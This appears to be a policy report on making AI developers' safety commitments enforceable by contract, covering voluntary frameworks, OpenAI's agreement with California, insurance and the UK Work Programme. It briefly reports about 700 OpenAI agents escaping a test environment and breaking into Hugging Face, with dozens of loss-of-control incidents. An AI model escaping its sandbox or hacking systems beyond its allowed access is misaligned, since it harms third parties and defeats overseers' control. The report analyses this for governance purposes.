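# Enforcing AI Developers' Safety Commitments by Contract: Measurable Targets, Baselines and Termination

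## What is a contractual safety commitment, and how does it differ from a voluntary one?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make many public promises about safety, known as safety commitments. A developer may promise to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft, limit who can use it, or withhold it altogether in stated circumstances. Most leading developers collect these commitments in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards each one requires.

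Such commitments are mostly voluntary. The developer writes them, judges whether it has kept them and can usually rewrite them. A contractual safety commitment is the same kind of promise, but the developer makes it to a counterparty, such as a government department that buys the model or a large business customer, in an agreement that a court will enforce. If the developer breaks the promise, the counterparty can sue, and the developer cannot remove the obligation by changing the commitments on its website.

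### One promise in two forms

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that fails a particular test, such as a set of questions that measures how much help the model gives to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

As a line in a published policy, the sentence doesn't specify which version of the test to use, who runs it, which version of the model is tested, what score counts as a failure, or whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff. The developer decides all of this itself, and can do so after seeing the score. If the model fails a week before launch, the company can rerun the test with different settings, conclude that the test no longer measures the real danger, or change the policy. It may get bad press and anger its employees, but it will rarely owe anybody compensation.

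A contract term with the same purpose might read:

> The Developer will not offer a Model to any customer unless the Model scores 2% or lower on Test X, version 3, run by Evaluator E on the final version of the Model. If the Developer breaches this term and does not withdraw the Model within ten days of written notice, the Buyer may terminate this agreement and recover the current year's fees.

The figures are illustrative. The 2% is the acceptance threshold, the value the measured result must reach for the developer to comply. The ten days are a cure period, the time a contractor has to correct a breach before the other side may end the agreement. Ending it because of a breach is called termination for cause.

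Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England look for an offer, an acceptance and consideration before they treat a promise as a contract. An offer is a definite proposal, acceptance is the other side's agreement to it, and consideration is whatever each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Here, the buyer gives money in return for the model and the promise about test X. A policy on a website normally lacks consideration because its readers give nothing in exchange for it, and a company that describes its policy as open to revision is unlikely to have made a definite offer. However, an American court may enforce a promise without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out, and a consumer protection agency can pursue a company whose public claims mislead customers. A reader who only felt reassured by a safety framework would struggle to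 win in court or persuade an agency to act.

Generally, only the parties to a contract, and outsiders they meant to benefit, can sue on it. The claimant must show a breach, which is an unexcused failure to do what was promised. The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the claimant in the position it would have been in if the promise had been kept. Courts sometimes order a party to do something or to stop doing it, and a serious breach generally entitles the other side to end the contract. It is unclear whether these remedies would worry a large AI company, partly because damages compensate for the buyer's loss, and most of the people a dangerous model would hurt are not the buyer.

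### The four parts of a performance-based contract

The clause about test X is a small performance-based contract, meaning that it ties payment or sanctions to measured results. It has four parts: a required result, a measurable standard, a plan for checking whether the standard is met, and an incentive or sanction.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's rulebook for purchases, contains most of this scheme. Older writing calls the method "performance-based contracting", but DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Change to Performance-based Acquisition* (2006) replaced that phrase with "performance-based acquisition" throughout the regulation. A general overhaul that began in 2025 changed the text again. According to *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, a guide on the law firm Wiley's website, a presidential order gave officials until 13 October 2025 to amend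 the regulation, and agencies began using the new wording before the formal amendments through "class deviations", which let a whole agency depart from the old rules.

Part 37 of the new text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to use performance-based methods "to the maximum extent practicable" when they buy services, except for construction, architecture, utilities and services incidental to a purchase of goods. Agencies must first prefer a performance-based contract at a firm fixed price, then a performance-based contract on other pricing terms, then any other contract. The table compares the federal rules with the example.

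| Part | Federal rule for service contracts | The test X example |
|---|---|---|
| Required result | The work statement must describe the outcome required, rather than "how" to achieve it or the estimated effort | Customers get no useful help with biological weapons |
| Measurable standard | The work statement must include meaningful, measurable standards as far as practicable | A score of 2% or lower on test X |
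| Plan for checking | Where the bidder proposes the standards, the agency must identify assessment methods and write them into the contract | Evaluator E tests the final version before release |
| Incentive or sanction | None in the performance-based subpart | The buyer recovers fees and may terminate |

Because of the gap in the last row, an agency could comply fully with the performance-based subpart and still have no special penalty for a missed standard. The sanction would then have to come from the payment terms, other clauses or the general law of breach. Part 37 also covers contracts that engage a contractor's time and effort to perform a task rather than to supply a finished item, so a plain software licence may well fall outside it. For AI safety terms, the federal rules are best treated as a drafting model that a buyer can use even where they do not apply.

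The requirements in the first two rows of the table differ slightly, and much of the difficulty with safety contracts comes from that difference. An input is what the developer puts into the work, such as 500 hours of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An output is what the developer directly produces, such as a score on test X or a published safety report. An outcome is the effect in the world, such as fewer people getting help with a weapon and fewer attacks. A buyer can count hours easily, but a developer can spend 500 hours and learn nothing. Outcomes matter most, but attacks are rare, and whether one happens depends on many people besides the developer. A test score falls between the two, and is worth writing into a contract only if better scores go with less harm. Part 37 does not define "outcome", so a federal buyer could probably satisfy it by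 asking for an output as defined here.

### The record of voluntary promises

Whether safety commitments need to be contractual depends partly on how well voluntary ones work. The best systematic evidence on voluntary commitments concerns promises that the White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered red-teaming, information sharing, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on large social problems.

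Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each excerpted from the original wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

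The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Security of model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the three best (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of its three indicators.

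A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company might guard its weights very well and still score zero because it doesn't disclose how. Nor had the companies promised to publish proof of most of these things. High scores can also mislead. Labelling of AI-generated content averaged 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and so met the indicators without doing anything. Meta earned its "protect children" point for an input, partnerships with two child-safety organisations, rather than for an outcome, and Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

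So the study shows that half the promises could not be verified from outside after more than a year, not that the companies broke them. That is arguably the more useful finding for anyone drafting a contract. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments. The wording was loose enough ("advance AI safety research") that two careful readers disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. There was also no baseline showing what each company would have done without signing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but the market rewards that anyway. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify a goal and what evidence would prove it had been met, fit the particular company or its place in the supply chain, and allow public verification. A competent contract drafter would ask for much the same and add a sanction for breach.

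The promise that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped in February 2026 was less vague. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework dating from September 2023, originally required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the early wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety work fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the more demanding safeguards are now among the recommendations.

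Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement that accompanied the policy. The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials did not settle the question either, because they took so long that newer models were out before the results were. Governments had been slow to act on safety, and one company alone might be unable to deliver some of the safeguards that the old policy envisaged for later models.

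Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, point out that the pledge Anthropic gave up had always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency"; from the second version it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. They add that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make that argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen.

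Still, many people had understood the old pledge as binding. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls hearing from Anthropic employees, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company to the mast. That is one person's memory of private conversations, but Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. Anthropic could change the policy easily because nobody outside the company had to consent. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose amendments, and the company's board approves them after consulting a trust that is part of Anthropic's governance. Under a contract, Anthropic would have had to use the collective action argument to negotiate with the other party, and if that party refused, Anthropic would have had to comply or pay for the breach. A contract that used the same thresholds would not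 have resolved the complaint that they were ambiguous.

The newest set of promises is voluntary, although it looks like a contract. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including ensuring that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"; have an internal team check that the controls work; bring in an independent external auditor; and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

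Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Of the four parts of a performance-based contract, the accord does fairly well on the required result, since it asks for something recognisable, a model that does not hack other people's systems. It also has the beginnings of a plan for checking, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can presumably choose its own. The accord has no acceptance threshold and no sanction. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies already took some of the steps or had already promised them.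 It also quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing". The signatories did allow that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and rates developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design. He acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgement. He includes voluntary commitments despite this weakness because they are the mechanism actually used to govern the most capable systems.

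### Where voluntary promises do better

Voluntary promises exist because companies could adopt them without waiting for a legislature or a willing buyer, which is a fair argument in their favour. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. California, New York and the EU then drew on these frameworks when they began to require developers to publish one. A dozen separately negotiated contracts would be unlikely to spread a new idea that fast. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, work across several legal systems at once, and aim for more than minimising legal risk. This last advantage matters because a company that expects a lawsuit over every missed target has a reason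 to promise very little.

A voluntary promise can also change what a company does. Anthropic says the need to comply with its own policy pushed it to build better classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It switched on the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. The safeguards exist, but the claim that the policy drove this work is the company's own.

A voluntary commitment is also easy for the developer to correct. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months. In October 2024 the company changed the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing. In the same revision, it reconsidered one of its original danger signs, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It decided that this ability, at the level first chosen,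 did not warrant the stricter safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. Both changes look like sensible corrections to rules written before anyone had much experience with them. Revisions have since become more frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, barely five weeks after version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

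A buyer who had paid for assessments every three months could have refused the longer interval, or charged for agreeing to it, even if the change improved the testing. The buyer could also have refused to agree to removing the pause.

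## Who could hold an AI developer to a safety contract?

A counterparty's power to refuse a weaker safety term matters only if it wants to use that power. Some buyers would rather have a model sooner or with fewer restrictions. For example, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 because it wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude. The table shows what each likely counterparty brings to a deal and whether it gains or loses when the developer takes more care.

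| Counterparty | What it gives | What it can demand | What it can observe | If the developer is more careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government buyer | Fees and a prestigious customer | Tests, audits, incident reports | Its own tests and whatever the contract opens to inspection | Gains from public safety, loses from delays and restrictions |
| Business customer | Fees | Accuracy, data security, compensation for losses | The model's behaviour in its own use | Gains from reliability, loses from delays and refusals |
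| Cloud or chip supplier | Computing power | Lawful use, security conditions | How much computing the developer uses, but rarely what for | Mostly loses, because less training means fewer sales |
| Investor | Capital | Board seats, information, vetoes | Accounts and board papers | Gains if care prevents a ruinous accident, loses if rivals get ahead |
| Insurer | Cover for stated losses | Testing, safeguards, notice of changes | Test results and past claims | Gains, because it pays fewer claims |
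| State attorney general | Approval of a transaction, or the end of a lawsuit | Changes in governance, reports, restrictions | Documents obtained by subpoena | Gains from public safety, but the state may lose business |

Governments have changed their suppliers' habits by contract before. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that the US government's cybersecurity framework became a "de facto standard" because so many large companies sell to the government. CSET proposes similar rules for AI, under which outside auditors would check suppliers, officials would keep the final decision, and contracts would require suppliers to report incidents. It warns that the government had trouble with its cybersecurity rules, including deciding how far to trust suppliers and how much to verify. CSET wrote the paper under a 2023 executive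 order that President Trump has since revoked.

Business customers care about safety as far as it affects their own money. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express the value that a company places on an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how much it might vary), and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a project has an expected return of 100, a standard deviation of 60 and a λ of 0.5. Its risk-adjusted value is 100 − 30 = 70. If a guarantee costs 10 and cuts the standard deviation to 20, the value rises to 90 − 10 = 80, so the company should want the guarantee. Some AI vendors already offer unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep their sales up. But E(X) includes only the company's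 own returns unless somebody adds the harm to everyone else. A bank that will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts has little reason to pay for one that is less useful to terrorists.

A cloud company could stop a developer very quickly, because the developer's models run on its machines. But it has little reason to, particularly if it owns a stake in the developer, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. Investors see more of a developer's work than customers do, but an investor with a $1 billion stake can lose at most $1 billion, however much damage the company does.

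### What California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI

The best-documented case of a state bargaining for safety terms is OpenAI's change of corporate structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later built its business in a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it planned to remove that business from the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

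After more than a year of review, both states let a revised plan go ahead on similar conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

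California's version looks much like an ordinary contract. Both sides signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI makes commitments, and in exchange the attorney general "shall not object" to the restructuring, which resembles the consideration that a contract needs. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot drop these terms the way Anthropic dropped its pause. It is unclear how binding each term is, because the memorandum labels them "representations", and a court might read some as descriptions of the new structure rather than promises about future conduct. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection on condition that OpenAI made its commitments. She would presumably enforce them through her powers over charities.

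The memorandum is weak as a performance-based contract because it sets no required safety score, cure period or fixed penalty. The safety committee can halt a release but is not required to, so OpenAI could comply fully even if the committee approved every model. The monitoring terms are better. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, the for-profit company must publish a report on its mission every year, and the foundation must give 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review those changes at the foundation's expense. But none of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs expressly requires OpenAI to report a safety incident.

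The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. The coalition calls this testimony encouraging but notes that nobody outside knows when or why the committee intervened. It also found no public evidence that the committee, which is made up of part-time directors, has its own staff to oversee the company.

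A more basic weakness is that the committee's right to approve safety decisions depends on another contract between the foundation and the for-profit company. The memorandum required the foundation to have a second director, besides Kolter, who was not on the company's board. According to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*, the foundation met this requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, so most of the people who would enforce the contract also run the company it binds.

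In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives unfair competition and public nuisance as legal grounds on its first page. The state could have sued on either ground even if it had never signed the memorandum.

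The remedies may explain the choice. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the count could be much higher if each misled customer were a separate violation. The court orders and the surrender of profits therefore matter most, and the memorandum does not mention either.

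The case also suggests that a state can learn little about a developer's safety incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged the 80-odd incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, and it answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Its spokesman describes an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and complains that the state has singled out one company for something every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are right, quarterly meetings and subpoenas did not get the attorney general a full list of incidents, and a business customer would learn even less.

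California also has something to lose by being strict. According to the memorandum, OpenAI brings the state over a billion dollars of economic benefit each year, and the first numbered term keeps the company's headquarters there. The state also couldn't easily repeat the bargain with another developer. It had leverage because OpenAI was a charity that needed its cooperation, and Google and Meta are not charities. An attorney general would normally have to sue them and settle the case. One advantage of that route is that a judge can make the settlement terms part of a court order and punish a breach as contempt.

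### Insurance against a model's errors

An insurer has the clearest financial interest in a developer being careful, at least while the policy is in force. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold insurance for the performance of AI systems since 2018 under the name aiSure.

Suppose a developer sells an invoice-reading model and guarantees the customer an error rate of 2% or lower. An independent tester checks a random sample every quarter, and an insurer agrees to pay the customer $50 for each error above the guaranteed level. If the model reads a million invoices in a year and the measured error rate is 3%, there are 10,000 excess errors and the insurer pays $500,000. The customer doesn't have to prove what each error cost, because the policy fixes the sum in advance.

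If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance of paying that amount, its expected cost is $50,000 a year, and it will charge somewhat more. If better testing reduces the chance to 4%, the expected cost falls to $20,000. The developer can justify spending up to about $30,000 a year on the testing, provided the insurer notices the improvement and passes on the saving. To set the price, the insurer needs to test the model before offering cover and to hear about every new version, since an update could change the error rate.

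Tomei and colleagues find some support for this mechanism in other markets. When insurers raised premiums for commercial property in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Cyber insurers charge companies with good security less, or refuse to cover those with bad security. But insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Insurers usually deal with this by making the policyholder pay the first part of any loss.

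A more serious problem is that many businesses use the same few underlying models. Suppose the insurer sells 200 policies like the one above. It expects to pay $10 million a year in total, but if all 200 customers rely on one model and a bad update breaks it, the insurer owes $100 million at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could spread such losses. An insurer sells these bonds to investors, who lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would still need to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and there is very little history to base an estimate on.

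An error rate is also a narrow measure of safety. A model could read 99% of invoices correctly and still help someone make a biological weapon. This policy wouldn't cover that, and even if it did, the insurer would pay the customer.

### People harmed by a model

Suppose a hospital buys a model under the clause about test X, the developer releases the model in breach of it, and an attacker uses the model to poison a stranger. The hospital can sue but has lost little, while the stranger who was harmed is not a party to the contract.

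Under American law, the stranger could sue on the contract only as an intended beneficiary, rather than an incidental one who merely happens to gain from the deal. California's Supreme Court set out a three-part test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must actually stand to benefit from the contract, giving that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and a lawsuit by the outsider must fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The poisoned stranger probably meets the first part. The other two are much harder to meet, because the hospital was buying software and a developer would not reasonably expect to owe damages to the whole public.

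English law depends more on the contract's wording. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit them and the parties did not intend otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. Companies often exclude these rights with a standard sentence.

Outsiders find it particularly hard to enforce government contracts, since almost any public contract benefits the public in some way. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug manufacturers for overcharging its clinics in breach of pricing agreements with the federal government. The agreements repeated duties from a statute, and Congress had not given the clinics a right to sue under it. If a state copied its AI safety law into a contract, outsiders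 could be unable to sue for the same reason.

A drafter who wants victims to be able to sue should therefore say so, with a term such as:

> Any person who suffers physical injury because the Developer offered a Model in breach of this clause may enforce the clause and recover damages from the Developer.

The victim would still have to prove that the breach caused the injury, which is difficult if the attacker could have found the same instructions elsewhere. The developer would also be exposed to claims from an unlimited number of strangers, so it would probably refuse, raise its price or insist on a cap on its liability.

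OpenAI's memorandum with California has no such term, and it limits its effect to the parties. People who think OpenAI has broken it have to persuade the attorney general to act, and he can decline. The Economic Security Project describes a coalition asking him to evaluate whether OpenAI's adherence to its commitments provides enough independent oversight.

Victims can also sue without a contract, by arguing that the developer was negligent or sold a defective product. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* mentions more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In such a case, the developer's safety contract with another party might help the claimant as evidence of the precautions the developer considered reasonable.

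### Agreements with testing institutes

Government testing institutes have more access to models than almost any customer, but they have few ways to enforce developers' promises to them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It presented them as a framework for joint research and testing, and did not announce any required test scores or any penalty for withholding a model. Some terms, such as those on confidentiality, may be binding, but the memoranda are unlikely to contain an enforceable duty to make a model safe.

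In 2025 the UK government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover work with its AI Security Institute. Both state that they are voluntary and not legally binding. If the institute finds a dangerous flaw in a model, it can tell the developer and the government, but it cannot use these agreements to stop the model's release.

The institutes could still strengthen a contract between other parties by doing the testing. For example, a government department could buy a model on condition that an institute tests the final version and reports a score below the acceptance threshold. The institute would be evaluator E in the clause about test X, and the department would have the right to terminate.

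### Contract compared with statute

A statute binds every company that meets its definition, whether or not that company would sign a contract. California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the providers are based, and requires those with the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Because these laws also bind rivals, they partly address Anthropic's complaint that a careful developer is put at a disadvantage while others race ahead.

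Statutes can leave gaps, however. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A buyer could close that gap with one sentence in the contract requiring notice whenever a model gets into a computer system without permission.

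A statute that makes published promises enforceable can also lead a developer to publish weaker ones. In May 2026, OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to its voluntary Preparedness Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one narrower. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while in the newer framework OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, whereas the newer one largely covers models it releases. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it violates the narrower framework. A large buyer could instead insist on the broader one as a term of the purchase, although OpenAI would have the same reason to resist being bound by it.

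Negotiating a contract can take about as long as passing a law. California's governor vetoed a first frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, after its sponsor had softened it to overcome industry objections. Delaware's attorney general negotiated terms with OpenAI during a review of its restructuring that ran from October 2024 to October 2025. A buyer with a standard clause could move much faster, particularly when an existing contract is due for renewal.

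The maximum penalties vary widely. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. New York's law sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum would be $600 million. A contract could set a larger sum than California's limit, but the buyer would need enough bargaining power to make the developer accept it and would have to persuade a court that the sum was reasonable compensation rather than a punishment.

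## What happened when governments paid contractors for measured results?

A clause like the one about test X assumes that the buyer can choose a sensible target, measure the result and act on a failure. Governments have tried to do this for decades when paying contractors to help unemployed people and former prisoners. Auditors and economists have closely studied three such schemes: the UK's Work Programme, a bond linked to reconvictions of people released from Peterborough prison, and training under the US Job Training Partnership Act.

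### The Work Programme

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions launched the Work Programme in June 2011 to get long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. The department split England, Scotland and Wales into 18 areas and signed 40 contracts with 18 main contractors. Each area had two or three contractors, and the department sent people at random to one of them, which decided how to help. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, reported in *The Work Programme* (2014) that the department expected to refer 2.1 million people at a total cost of £2.8 billion.

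A contractor earned a fee of £400 to £600 for each claimant it took on, but the fee fell each year and reached zero in the fourth. It earned a larger sum once that person had worked for three or six months, depending on the type of claimant, and another payment for every four weeks they stayed in work after that. The department expected 80% of its spending to depend on results, compared with 60% under the previous programme.

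The contracts also set a minimum performance level, which worked as an acceptance threshold. The National Audit Office's *A commentary for the Committee of Public Accounts on the Work Programme* (2012) explains how the department calculated it. The baseline was an estimate that 5% of the people referred by 31 March 2012 would have found lasting work by then without the programme. Contractors had to beat this by a tenth:

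5% × 1.10 = 5.5%

Both figures are low because few people had been on the programme long enough to complete three or six months in a job. They were also very close. Out of every 1,000 people, a contractor needed 55 in lasting work, and 50 of those would have found it anyway.

No contractor reached 5.5%. The result was 1.0% for jobseekers aged 25 and over, 0.9% for younger jobseekers, and 0.6% for new claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their ability to work. By the end of July 2012 the figure for all participants had risen to 3.6%, still below the 11.9% implied by the department's original assumptions.

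The National Audit Office explained these numbers by saying that the department had probably set the baseline for the early months too high. That is more plausible than the literal reading, which is that the programme stopped people from finding work. Delays in making and checking claims also left some successes out of the count. The chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee came close to the literal reading in the committee's *Report examines performance of the Work Programme*, where she called the results worse than the department's own forecast for having no programme at all.

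The Department for Work and Pensions' *Statement in response to Public Accounts Committee report on the Work Programme* reported that 9.8% of those who joined in June 2011 had been in sustained work. This figure isn't comparable with 3.6%, because those people had had the longest time to find a job, but the difference shows how much the result depended on whom the department counted and when. The department kept its baseline for the programme as a whole, arguing that the data behind it already covered periods of economic difficulty.

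A control group of similar people who did not join the programme would have helped settle the argument. Random referral allowed a fair comparison between two contractors in the same area, but not between either contractor and no help. In 2014 the National Audit Office recommended that future programmes use control groups.

By then the first participants had finished their two years, and results had risen to roughly the level of earlier programmes. The table shows the share who got a lasting job, defined as six months of work for the jobseekers and three months for the claimants with an illness or disability.

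| | Jobseekers aged 25 and over | New Employment and Support Allowance claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' forecast when they bid | 42% | 24% |
| Department's original minimum | 33% | 22% |
| Result for people who had finished | 27% | 11% |
| Comparable earlier programmes | 26% and 34% | 12% |

#### Neglect of harder cases

The department knew that contractors in earlier programmes had "parked" difficult cases, taking people on and then doing little for them. It tried to prevent this by paying more for harder cases. A contractor could earn up to £5,900 for a new Employment and Support Allowance claimant, compared with £3,995 for a jobseeker aged 25 or over.

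The higher price did not stop contractors from cutting their planned spending. In their bids for 20 contracts that the National Audit Office examined, contractors planned to spend an average of £1,360 on each of these claimants. They later cut this by 54% to £630, which was less than the £870 they expected to spend on each person in the largest group of jobseekers.

A rough calculation suggests why. If 22% of claimants had found lasting work, as the department expected, contractors would have earned at most 22% × £5,900, or about £1,300, per person referred. At the actual rate of 11%, the maximum was about £650. For jobseekers aged 25 or over, a 27% success rate gave a maximum of about £1,080. The higher price for harder cases was therefore worth less per person referred than the ordinary price, as the contractors complained.

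Lower spending doesn't prove that contractors neglected people, since some told the auditors that they had moved to group sessions and less frequent contact, which they thought suited people further from being ready for work. The department couldn't easily check this because it had let contractors write their own minimum service standards. The 18 contractors wrote 212 standards in total, and only four contractors set different standards for different groups. A monthly check of 1,000 case files found that 46% of participants had had no contact with their contractor for two months, but the sample included people who had already left the programme.

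The MPs on the Public Accounts Committee were less cautious than the auditors. Their *Work programme* (2014) concluded that the higher payments had not stopped contractors from concentrating on easier cases and giving little help to harder ones, often people with disabilities or mental health problems.

#### Bonuses and termination

The department had trouble punishing contractors who did badly. By December 2012 all of them had performance improvement plans, and the department had sent formal letters demanding better results on seven contracts. The contracts also allowed it to send more people to the better contractor in an area, but only if that contractor was meeting the minimum level, and at first none was. The department had to amend the contracts before it could start moving people, which it did in nine areas from August 2013.

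The performance measure was a worse problem. The department divided the number of people who reached the three- or six-month mark in a year by the number it referred to the contractor that year, and these were mostly different people. Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 people in a year and 300 earlier participants reach the mark, giving a score of 30%. If the department refers only 600 people the next year and another 300 earlier participants reach the mark, the score rises to 50%, although the contractor has done no better.

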